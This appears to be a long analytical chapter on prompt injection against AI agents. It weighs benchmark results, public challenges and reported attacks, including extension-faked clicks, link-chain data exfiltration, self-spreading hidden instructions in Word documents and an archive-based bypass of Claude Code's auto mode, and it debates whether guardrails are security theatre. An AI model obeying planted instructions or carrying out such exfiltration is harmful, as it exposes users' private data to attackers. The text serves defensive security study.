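The strongest public evidence in favour of model-level safeguards comes from a challenge run independently of any laboratory. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Fernando Irarrázaval (2026) describes giving an OpenClaw assistant called Fiu an email address and inviting readers of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, to make it reveal a file of secrets. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a security prompt of about 15 lines, which named the file and told the model never to reveal it. Within three days, 1,600 people had sent 4,000 emails. They posed as administrators and compliance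 auditors, wrote in several languages and claimed to be Fiu from the future. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports a final count of 6,000 attempts and no leak.

If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, 6,000 failures would imply a success rate below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. They were neither, but the result is still impressive for a defense made up of 15 lines of text and the model's training. It also fits Willison's impression that the labs' training has made it much harder for injections to succeed.

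The conditions favoured the defender. Senders averaged about three emails each, and Irarrázaval says most attacks were single messages rather than attempts to build on a reply. He couldn't afford to have Fiu answer everything, so most senders learned little from a failure. He considers a patient attacker with 20 exchanges more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once. Irarrázaval did publish the agent's configuration, so a determined entrant could have rehearsed on a copy, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

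Around the five-hundredth email, Fiu noted in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. It began to skip messages as probable injections, so Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. An assistant that receives one malicious email among a week's ordinary mail has no such warning, and it can't skip mail whenever it feels suspicious, because reading the mail is its job. The challenge also counted only one kind of failure, the leak of a secret that Fiu had no reason ever to mention.

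Other researchers' tests of the same model show how much the result depends on the test. VentureBeat reports the coding and computer-use figures from Anthropic's system card. The browser figures come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, which summarizes the system card for a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.6 | Attacker's opportunity | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
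| Irarrázaval's email challenge | About 6,000 emails, few replies | 0 emails |
| Coding, without added safeguards | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Computer use, without added safeguards | 1 attempt | 17.8% |
| Computer use, without added safeguards | 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Computer use, with added safeguards | 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Browser, without added safeguards | Automated attack | 80.41% of scenarios |
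| Browser, with added safeguards | Automated attack | 7.43% of scenarios |
| Jain and colleagues, 21 scenarios | 15 rounds, sees every answer | 7.9% of battles |
| Jain and colleagues, password scenario (repeat test) | 15 rounds, sees every answer | 50% of battles |

The model is the same in every row, so the differences must come from the tests. The number of attempts explains some of them, as the two rows for computer use without safeguards show. It can't explain the gap between coding and computer use, because the attacker had 200 attempts in each but achieved none of his goals in coding and more than three-quarters of them in computer use. This may be because a coding tool returns outside text in a marked block, whereas a screenshot mixes it with the user's own material and the program's buttons. The two computer-use figures for 200 attempts are rough because, like those for Sonnet 4.6,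 they probably rest on only 14 goals.

How well a safeguard holds also depends on the agent's job. Irarrázaval could give Fiu a rule with no exceptions, but an agent that configures databases has to use passwords, and an agent that browses has to act on what it finds. The email challenge is therefore good evidence about an assistant that reads mail and guards one file, but little evidence about one that also pays invoices.

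### Newer models, by type of environment

Anthropic's models have become much better at resisting attacks since Opus 4.6. In the computer-use test with extended thinking and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 0.43% of the time against Mythos Preview. In the browser test, also without safeguards, the attacker succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 119 of 148 scenarios and against Mythos Preview in one, or in none when safeguards were on.

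The browser test also shows how quickly a good score can go out of date. In Sonnet 4.6's own system card, the attacker succeeded in only 1.29% of browser scenarios without safeguards. In the later test, the attacker succeeded against the same model in 55.41%. Anthropic had almost certainly strengthened the attack in the meantime. Mythos Preview's near-perfect result is more impressive because it came from the harder test, but a still stronger test could produce a much worse score.

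Claude Opus 5 followed in July 2026. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives its results on a Gray Swan benchmark that mixes coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, with 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 2.6% of the time against Claude Mythos 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 5.9% against Sonnet 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on an earlier Gray Swan test, attackers with ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time against Opus 4.5.

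Gray Swan's benchmark seems to draw on a collection of existing attacks, so its 15 attempts are probably not successive revisions by an attacker learning from earlier ones. The ranking may also depend on which models the attackers originally targeted, because attacks transferred poorly between models in Jain and colleagues' replays. The comparison predates OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, so it doesn't show how well either resists attacks.

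Anthropic reported that browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.70% of the time without safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them. The 3.70% presumably counts attempts, since no whole number of scenarios out of 129 gives that figure. The Decoder reported the second result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Zero out of 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios, which is low for one user but high for a company with thousands of agents browsing all day.

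The added safeguards probably account for much of this result. They include classifiers that look for injections in what the model reads and another that reviews risky actions before they run. Their effectiveness depends on the version. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone. The old safeguards reduced this only slightly, to 7.6%, while the improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

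Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test that Anthropic reports for it. But according to its system card, it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The cheaper Haiku 5.5, released in October, largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, where most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use. Most of these tests left out the extra safeguards that customers get.

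Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. The company has an interest in good results, although it has also published many bad ones. Its tests avoid one limitation of the academic work, since Nasr and colleagues mostly attacked research prototypes attached to general-purpose models. A developer can repeatedly retrain the model and its classifiers together against the attacks its own staff have found. This retraining may explain why the newest products do so much better than the twelve defences did. It may also be that no outsider has yet put the same effort into attacking them.

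### Attacks on shipped agents in July 2026

Tests of a model leave out much of the software around it. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research from about ten days in July 2026 in which four teams each broke AI agents. One team, Manifold Security, found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, which did not check whether a person had clicked to start a task. Any other extension in the same browser could fake the click that starts one of Claude's nine built-in tasks, and so make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had turned on a setting that lets Claude act without asking.

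The attacker in this case doesn't have to manipulate the model, because the model receives what looks like an ordinary request from its user. A model that resisted every injection in testing would have been just as exposed. But the attack only works if the victim has installed a malicious extension, which is much harder to arrange than sending an email.

Willison's running weblog collection, *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes two more attacks from the same month. Claude's chat assistant can open web pages, and Anthropic had used ordinary software to restrict it to addresses the user had typed or its search tool had returned. This rule prevents Claude from adding private data to an attacker's address and visiting it. Ayush Paul noticed that Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. He built a site that gave a false reason for working through a series of links,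 and Claude's choice of links spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. The attack had to both deceive the model and exploit a gap in the rule. Anthropic closed the gap by preventing Claude from following such links.

The other attack relied on the model alone. Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document that Microsoft's Copilot for Word would later use as source material. Copilot could treat the instructions as part of the user's request, follow them in altering the new document, and copy the hidden text into it. The new document could then spread the attack to the next person who used it as a source. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before Måløy published, but no mitigation covered the whole class of attack by then.

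These reports show that the attacks work, but not how often they would work across many users and tasks. For Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, there is evidence both of whether attacks work and of how often. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most plans, so that classifiers approve the agent's actions instead of the user. Anthropic had commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode on 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package whose instructions look like a normal step in running a project's tests.

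Later that month the researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode with Opus 5 that he says works 80% of the time. He got Claude Code to download and unpack an archive, then run ordinary-looking code that loaded a malicious file from the archive without Claude noticing. A reader pointed out to Willison that this isn't strictly prompt injection, because Claude never obeyed an instruction from the attacker's site. Trajectory Labs had tested whether planted instructions could steer the agent, which Rehberger's attack didn't require. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to shut it down, but auto mode blocked Claude's command.

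## Whether a model could ever be robust enough to stand alone

Anthropic's latest models resist prompt injection far better than its models of a year earlier, but many security researchers think training will never fully solve the problem, and OpenAI has called a full solution unlikely. The claim that the weakness is permanent can mean that no model will ever be immune to prompt injection, or that no model will ever be robust enough to protect an agent without other safeguards. Most arguments for permanence support the first claim, but a company choosing a safeguard needs to know whether the second is true.

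### No enforced line between instructions and data

Programmers have met this kind of problem before. In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends a program more data than it has room for. The excess spills into neighbouring memory, and the processor runs the attacker's bytes as code. Modern processors let the operating system mark a region of memory as writable or executable, but not both. The attacker's bytes still reach memory, but the processor does not run them. Parameterised queries protect a database in much the same way, and neither protection depends on recognising that the data is malicious.

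Language models have no such mechanism, which is why David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns security professionals against treating prompt injection as another SQL injection. Detecting attacks, training models to prefer the developer's instructions and marking outside text are all, in his view, attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. He suggests treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model. Of the future, he says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt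 injection.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) presents a theorem that an attacker can get past any separation between trusted instructions and untrusted text that a model has acquired purely by learning. Some text exists that will make the model treat an untrusted passage as a trusted instruction with a probability above zero. That is a low bar, because a language model gives practically every possible next token some probability. Even without an attack, there is a minute chance that an email assistant will forward the inbox to a stranger. The theorem rules out a guarantee that the separation will hold, but it doesn't establish whether an attacker needs ten attempts or ten billion.

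Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give a formula for part of the problem. Suppose an observer sees one of the model's internal representations and has to say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate that any observer can achieve is

½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of representations are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. At 0 the observer can only guess and is wrong half the time. At 0.999998 he is wrong once in a million. Pant and colleagues show that TV is below 1 for the representations a model starts with, because a word such as "the" has the same vector wherever it appears. For the later representations, from which the model decides what to do, they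 assume the overlap and do not prove it. Their result also excludes models that process the two kinds of text separately, and agents in which outside software decides what to allow.

There is better evidence that today's models give too little weight to the tags that mark where text came from. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags for a system message, a user, a tool and other roles, then trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. On a real conversation, however, it responded mainly to style. It gave passages that sounded like the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% under user tags. Across 1,000 attempts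 to make agents leak data, the attacker succeeded 2% of the time where this role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. These results come from particular models, though, and different training or a different architecture might change them.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tests a different architecture. The software that assembles a model's input can usually identify which text came from outside. In this design, it rotates the vector of every outside token by a fixed amount, so the model receives a different vector for "the" in an email than for "the" in an instruction. An attacker can't forge this label because he controls only the words, not the vectors. The researchers fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters this way, without including any attacks in the training data. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45%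 to 36% on another. Both benchmarks used fixed attacks, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

Some attacks succeeded even though the label was always correct. A processor blocks the execution of data, but the label, a rotated vector, only gives the model information about where a word came from. The model must still learn to use that information. An unforgeable label makes this easier to learn, but a guarantee would require something that stops the model from acting on text labelled as data.

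Attackers learned to get around even the processor's protection by sending data that makes a program run pieces of its own legitimate code in a harmful order. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges this and warns of a similar problem in agents, where hostile data can corrupt the arguments of a tool call even if the agent follows no outside instructions. For example, an assistant could obey only its user and still pay the right invoice to a false account number.

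### Instructions that an agent should obey

Perfect separation would also stop agents from doing much of their work, since they have to learn from a tool's documentation and follow up what they find. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. An agent that ignores the statement will hold up the refund even if the head approved it. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether the statement is true, and labelling it as data doesn't settle that.

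Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian build on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what conditions it may be shared. They apply the same test to an agent's actions. An attacker gives the agent false information about one of these factors, such as a forged approval, that would make the action appropriate if it were true.

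Their theorem starts from two situations. In one, the action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has produced the same appearance and the action is inappropriate. The agent observes exactly the same thing in both, and "observes" covers everything available to it when it decides, including its memory and the result of any check it has made. Let p be the probability that it acts on that observation. Then

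probability of carrying out the attack + probability of blocking the legitimate request = p + (1 − p) = 1.

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of one half or more, and an agent that always responds in the same way is certain to make one of them. The theorem proves that no policy can avoid both errors when the observations are identical. It does not prove that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out. If the agent can look up the department head's approval in a reliable record, the observations differ and the theorem no longer applies to that pair. They also argue informally that a fully autonomous agent will always face the trade-off, because attackers can invent endless contexts and each method of verification covers only some. This prediction about deployments is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the proof.

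The proof also doesn't depend on the agent running on a language model. It applies equally to an accounts clerk or a mail filter with the same information. It is therefore an argument for getting the missing facts rather than expecting better judgement to make up for them.

For example, suppose, using invented numbers, that a fraudulent refund costs the company $500, holding up a genuine one costs $20 in staff time, and 1% of the requests that look like this are fraudulent. Paying them all costs an average of $5 per request and blocking them all costs $19.80, so the company should pay. It should start blocking once more than about 3.8% are fraudulent, which could happen quickly after criminals discover that the agent pays. But if a $3 phone call to the department head reliably settles whether a request is genuine, calling is cheaper than either.

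Most of the failures in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments were avoidable. In one experiment, an attacking model revised emails to make an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a reply its user had not authorised. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unoptimised emails. The most common trick was to quote a forged earlier message from the user. A search of the user's sent mail could have exposed many of these forgeries, but the assistant had no such tool, and its system message told it not to ask the user before sending. The result shows how easily a capable model acts on a forgery, but it doesn't measure how often the forgery would be impossible to detect.

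Clearer instructions helped too. In 100 scenarios with no attacker, a colleague's email asked the agent to do a task it was allowed to do and to send an outside message it was not allowed to send. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and 12% for GPT-5.2.

Training against injections can make this kind of judgement worse. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that falsely claimed authorisation, while MetaSecAlign, the injection-trained version of the same model, replied to 88.2%. The false claims made little difference, since the models replied to 49.8% and 85.1% of matching emails without them, respectively. Both models seem to have been poor at working out what the user had permitted, and MetaSecAlign's training addressed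 a different problem.

### The record of image classifiers

Researchers spent years trying to make image classifiers robust before anyone built agents on language models. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine supposedly held even against an attacker with full access to the model.

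The standard attack calculates the gradient, which shows how each small change to the picture would affect the classifier's error, and changes the picture in many small steps that increase the error. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless, for instance by adding a processing step that has no gradient or by altering the picture at random. The attack could then no longer find the images that fooled the classifier, but those images still existed. Athalye and colleagues recovered a usable gradient by substituting a smooth approximation for the processing step and averaging over the random changes. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

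The other two used adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. The better of them still classified 47% of images correctly under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Athalye and colleagues did not invalidate its developers' claims. So at least one method has worked, though only to a limited degree.

Progress since then has been slow. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 74% accuracy under attack on the same pictures, but it used a different attack, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. The study predicts that accuracy would level off at about 90% with more computing power and data. It estimates that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer show what their labels say. If so, the last ten points reflect a problem with the test, since no classifier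 could get those images right, much as no agent can tell apart two emails that look identical.

How far this record applies to agents is debatable. The researchers who attacked image classifiers had the models' weights, which an outsider doesn't have for Claude or GPT. Effective attacks are also harder to search for in text, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount as he can a pixel. On the other hand, an attacker can write whatever he likes in an email, while the changes to images had to be nearly invisible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites the attacks on classifiers and the more recent ones on language models as evidence that persistent attackers will always get round model-based separation, and rightly calls this a conjecture. The record is a good reason to distrust a new defence that only its inventors have attacked, but it is much weaker evidence about models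 ten years from now.

### Nothing to check a model against

Testing can find failures but can't show that there are none. Athalye and colleagues write that an attacker needs only one way through, while a defender "must show no attack can succeed". Engineers sometimes do this with a proof, which requires an exact statement of what the system should do. For an image classifier, part of that statement is easy to write: the label must not change if no pixel changes by more than a given amount. Athalye and colleagues left two defences out of their study because the security claims for those defences were provable.

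Nobody has an equivalent statement for an email assistant. A small change to a picture doesn't change what it shows, but adding "not" to an email can reverse its meaning. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that models that decide what an agent may do have no formal specification of which actions to allow after which histories, so nobody can prove that they will apply the intended policy. For example, what counts as sensitive under a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on the situation.

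Language models are not yet reliable at writing the specifications either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on how to specify and check agents' plans. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. These percentages may not hold elsewhere, because the review gives most of its main findings the lowest grade of certainty, since each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings.

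A model could in principle resist every attack that anyone will ever try, but without a specification no one could prove it. Software outside the model has the same difficulty, because a program that enforces a badly written policy will enforce the mistakes. Simple rules, however, are easier to verify in that software than in a model. "Never forward mail outside the company" is easy to state and to check in a mail server, but it is very hard to prove that a network with billions of parameters will follow the rule whatever text it receives.

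### Raising the cost of an attack

A safeguard can be adequate without being unbreakable. An attacker always has some chance of guessing an encryption key, but encryption is still considered adequate because the expected amount of computation needed is enormous. Training could likewise make injections take so much effort that hardly any attacker would bother. This is a sound reply to the theorems about forgery, which rule out only a probability of exactly zero. It also fits the accepted-loss standard, under which a model might well be adequate on its own for an assistant with little worth stealing.

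But cryptographers can estimate how much computation an attack needs, on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard. For a model, researchers can judge the effort needed only from the attacks people have tried so far, and one new idea could suddenly reduce it, as happened to the image defences in 2018. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says attackers have kept succeeding without much more effort. The recent results for Anthropic's models suggest that the effort has begun to rise, at least in the company's own tests. Even so, attackers can reuse a text that works. Spending $10,000 to find one isn't worthwhile for stealing a single $5,000 payment, but it is if the same text works on ten companies' agents.

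### Trusting people who can be deceived

People also fall for fraud, and employers still let them handle money. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), a position paper mainly from NVIDIA, compares a coding agent that may install a malicious package because a web page recommended it with people, who often follow troubleshooting advice from the internet without checking it. If being deceivable disqualified someone from all authority, no company could employ anyone, so it would be unreasonable to demand that a model be impossible to fool before it may send an email.

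The comparison doesn't support relying on the model alone, because companies rarely rely on one person alone when much is at stake. A clerk who pays invoices may have a spending limit, a colleague who countersigns large payments and an auditor who checks the accounts afterwards. He can also ask a colleague in person about a request. And an attacker could practise on an exact copy of an agent 200 times before approaching it, or use the same sentence on 100,000 identical agents in one afternoon, neither of which is possible with human clerks. An agent no easier to fool than an average employee could therefore still be riskier to leave unsupervised.

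### Narrow tasks over structured input

Xiang and colleagues think developers can make model robustness more manageable by having the surrounding system restrict what the model can see and decide. They accept that some security decisions are too complicated for fixed rules and need a learned model. That model might, for example, receive a proposed change to an agent's plan in a fixed format and judge only whether the change is malicious, without reading the web page that prompted it.

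Restricting the inputs a model can receive should help secure it. Suppose a model approves or rejects expense claims, and ordinary software gives it only one of ten categories, one of 20 bands for the amount and one of 50 departments. The developer can test all 10,000 possible claims and record the answers. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the developer then knows how it will answer every claim. An attacker can still lie about the category, but can't hide an instruction in it. If the developer adds a comment box, there are far too many possible inputs to test, and an attacker can again write instructions to the model.

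Few useful tasks are that small, and Xiang and colleagues give an argument but do not measure how much robustness improves in between. They also accept that some requests stay ambiguous however good the model is. If a user asks for a summary of "urgent" emails, only the user knows what counts as urgent. The reply is still the most promising of the three for anyone who wants to rely on a model's judgement. But the model in this design does not stand alone, because ordinary software has to enforce the restriction to 10,000 claims, keep free text out and limit what the model's answer can trigger.

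## The argument that a last-line safeguard is security theatre

Some critics call a model-level safeguard with no other defence behind it security theatre, which they consider worse than being imperfect. Bruce Schneier used the term in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*, and journalists soon applied it to airport checks. A measure is security theatre only if it makes somebody feel safer, so the criticism is about people as well as software.

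### Feeling safer and being safer

Schneier (2009), in *Beyond Security Theater*, defined security theatre as measures that make people feel more secure "without doing anything to actually improve their security". His examples include office lobby guards who check visitors for photo ID, although nobody has explained why a person with ID is less dangerous. He also cites the National Guard troops who carried unloaded guns in US airports after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

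Schneier had used a looser definition two years earlier. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) described a maternity ward where every baby wore an electronic bracelet that set off an alarm at the door. About 233 infants had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, or roughly one in 375,000 born. The bracelets may have prevented an occasional abduction, but Schneier thought that hospitals used them mainly to reassure mothers. He called this theatre too, meaning security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". He approved of it because parents were more afraid than the risk justified and the bracelets brought their fear closer to the actual risk, but he objected to theatre that made people feel safer than they were.

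A filter that stops half of all prompt injections against an AI agent improves security, so it can't be theatre by the 2009 definition, however much its vendor exaggerates. Critics of such filters need a broader definition, in which security theatre is any measure that makes people feel safer without making them correspondingly safer. This definition covers both the unloaded guns and the oversold filter.

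Critics often confuse three claims about a safeguard: that it does nothing, that it does too little for the job, and that it makes people believe they are safe. A safeguard is theatre only if it does nothing or too little and people falsely believe it makes them safe. A flimsy clasp on a diary is poor security, but it isn't theatre if the owner knows it is easy to force. Similarly, a study in which attackers beat a filter 90% of the time shows that the filter does too little against those attackers, but provides no evidence about what its owners believed.

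### The argument and its advocates

The case against a last-line safeguard has four premises:

1. Nothing behind the safeguard would stop the harm.
2. A determined attacker will get past it.
3. One success is enough.
4. The people who rely on the safeguard believe otherwise, and give the agent more power as a result.

If the first three are true, the safeguard is inadequate against that attacker. The conclusion that it is theatre also needs the fourth.

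Willison has made the best-known case for the third premise. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) noted that guardrail vendors usually claim to catch "95% of attacks" or similar, and replied that "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade". He explained why in a late-2023 interview with the analyst firm RedMonk. If a defence works 99% of the time, attackers will keep trying until they find an attack in the other 1%. They may then save it for later, sell it, or post it on Reddit for thousands of people to use at once. A high average success rate across many attacks therefore offers little protection, because everyone can switch to the attack that works.

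A web developer who stops only 95% of SQL injections deserves a failing grade, because parameterised queries would stop them all. Willison told RedMonk that nobody had an equivalent fix for prompt injection, so the alternatives to a 95% filter are an agent with no filter, an agent with less power, or no agent. For an assistant with free access to his email, Willison chose no agent, saying that if developers can't prove the assistant will ignore instructions from strangers, "we can't build it". Willison's failing grade for a 95% filter is best read as advice about what to build. It doesn't show that adding the filter fails to make an agent safer.

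Schulhoff goes further, arguing that guardrails neither stop attackers nor deter them, and that they "likely make you overconfident in your security posture". His best evidence that they don't stop attackers is the study of twelve defences that he wrote with Nasr, Carlini and others. He also argues that the number of possible prompts to a model like GPT-5 is a one followed by a million zeros, so a guardrail that caught 99% of attacks would still miss more than anyone could test in the lifetime of the universe. This argument is much weaker, because nearly all of those prompts are gibberish that no agent would act on. Attackers care about how long it takes to find a prompt that works, which the study measured directly.

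Schulhoff has a commercial interest in the dispute. He sells courses in AI security and AI red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and his company offers a certification exam, private red-teaming and advice to businesses. His essay advertises these services, and a company that stopped buying guardrails might spend the money on his training. But he also tells readers, without giving a source, that attacks of this kind won't be a concern in 99% of deployments, which could discourage them from buying his services.

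In February 2026 he also withdrew part of the essay. He had claimed that an injection could still succeed against CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that limits an agent's actions from outside the model, when a task involved both reading and sending email. In an added note, he admits that he mischaracterised the original design and that the attack doesn't work against it. The mistake doesn't affect his criticism of guardrails, but it does mean that he had underrated one of the alternatives.

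### What stands behind the safeguard

Whether a safeguard is the last line of defence depends on the system around it. Suppose two companies install the same classifier to screen their assistants' email. At the first, the mail server allows forwarding only to the chief of staff, while at the second, the assistant can forward anything to anyone. The classifier misses the same malicious email at both companies, but only the second company's emails are leaked to the attacker. The first premise is therefore a claim about a particular deployment, and a critic who calls the classifier itself theatre overlooks what the rest of the system allows the assistant to do.

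Attacks on real products show how quickly that fact can change. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found ways to steal data through prompt injection between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack. He reports that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by closing the route through which the data left. Such a fix adds a safeguard behind the model that limits what a fooled model can do, but it doesn't make the model harder to fool.

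Vendors can't do this for users who connect their own tools. Someone who links a mail account, a web browser and a company database to one agent may have created a new way for data to get out that none of the three suppliers knows about. The premise probably holds more often for these home-made combinations than for finished products. Owners can also be wrong about which other safeguards back up their models, as Meta discovered in 2026.

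### Attackers who persist and attackers who give up

The second premise is well supported for most published defences, which adaptive attackers usually beat. It is less certain for the newest commercial agents, whose makers report low attack success rates even after many attempts. The theorems about permanent weakness don't resolve this uncertainty because they don't establish how many attempts an attacker needs. The premise therefore can't be tested until "determined" is defined precisely, for example as making 200 attempts while able to see the agent's replies.

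Schulhoff says guardrails don't deter attackers. This matters because even a guardrail that can be beaten would protect its owner if it persuaded attackers to go elsewhere. In his live contests, people who faced guardrails kept going, even if it took them a bit longer. But contestants have signed up to break things, and a criminal with many other possible victims has more reason to move on, so the contests are weak evidence about criminals.

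In *Beyond Fear*, Schneier wrote that security theatre "scares off stupid attackers and those who just don't want to take the risk" (quoted in TechTarget's *What is security theater?*). Fear of being caught probably matters less for prompt injection than at an airport, since someone who emails an attack from another country runs little risk of being caught. A filter that attackers can't see won't frighten them. It can still block crude attacks, though, and Google's search of the open web found mostly crude attacks.

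Schneier's later objection to airport screening applies to filters that only recognise familiar attacks. He argued that confiscating liquids and screening shoes wastes money if terrorists can switch to solids and hide them elsewhere. Likewise, a filter trained on phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" gives attackers a reason to word their attacks as polite business emails instead. How much this matters depends on whether the agent's likely attackers will bother to change tactics.

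### When one success is enough

A single successful attack can do permanent harm if it exposes private data, but it does not make a web summariser unsafe if the only result is a bad summary. Willison draws a similar distinction. He told RedMonk that someone who tricks a chatbot into giving a recipe for napalm has mostly embarrassed its maker, since the recipe is available elsewhere, whereas an attacker who reaches private data has taken it for good. His objection to a 1% failure rate is about these permanent losses.

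Some losses are more serious than a bad summary but, unlike the theft of a letter, can be reversed. If an agent deletes a calendar, the calendar's owner can restore it from a backup. But a loss is only reversible in practice if somebody notices in time and has the power to undo it. An attacker who gets an agent to make a payment and then delete the bank's warning about it may make a reversible loss permanent.

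"One success" can mean one compromised agent, which is often a tolerable loss, or one working method, which an attacker can reuse on every similar agent. Willison's remark about Reddit uses the second meaning.

### Whether protection leads people to take more risk

The fourth premise is a claim about behaviour, and Schulhoff presents no data for it. In his account of a typical sale, which he admits is "somewhat speculative", a security vendor attacks a company's models with automated tools, shows the head of security the alarming results, and then sells a guardrail that supposedly catches nearly everything. He also reports that several people in the industry doubt how well such products work in practice. Their complaints include misleading evaluations and a reliance on performance in English, although translating an attack is a well-known way to get it past a filter. If they are right, some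 buyers may be paying for protection with weaknesses they don't know about, but this doesn't show how confident the buyers are or what they do next.

His story can even describe the harmless kind of theatre. Suppose the company's only model is a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours and has no access to tools or private data. The demonstration frightens the head of security more than the risk warrants, and the guardrail calms him down. Like the hospital's bracelets, the guardrail makes fear more proportionate to the risk, though an accurate explanation of the risk would have been cheaper.

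A more worrying buyer uses the guardrail as a reason to give an agent more power. Researchers in other fields call this risk compensation: people take more risk because they feel better protected. Its effect on an agent is easy to calculate. Suppose a filter lets through a fraction r of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the owner responds by allowing losses m times as large. The new expected loss is r × m times the old one, so the owner is worse off from attacks whenever

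m > 1/r.

For a filter that stops 95% of otherwise successful attacks, r is 0.05 and the limit is a factor of 20. The imaginary payment agent receives 1,000 planted instructions a year, follows 1% of them and can pay out at most $50 each time, so it loses $500 a year without the filter and $25 with it. If the owner then raises the payment limit to $5,000, a factor of 100, the expected loss becomes $2,500, five times what it was with no filter.

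The owner may still have made a good decision. If the higher limit saves $10,000 a year in staff time, accepting another $2,475 in fraud is worthwhile. People often buy better protection so that they can take more risk. But if the 95% came from a fixed list of old attacks and the filter stops only 30% of the attacks criminals actually send, the owner has made a bad decision based on a false belief about the filter. The expected loss is then $35,000, far more than the $10,000 saved.

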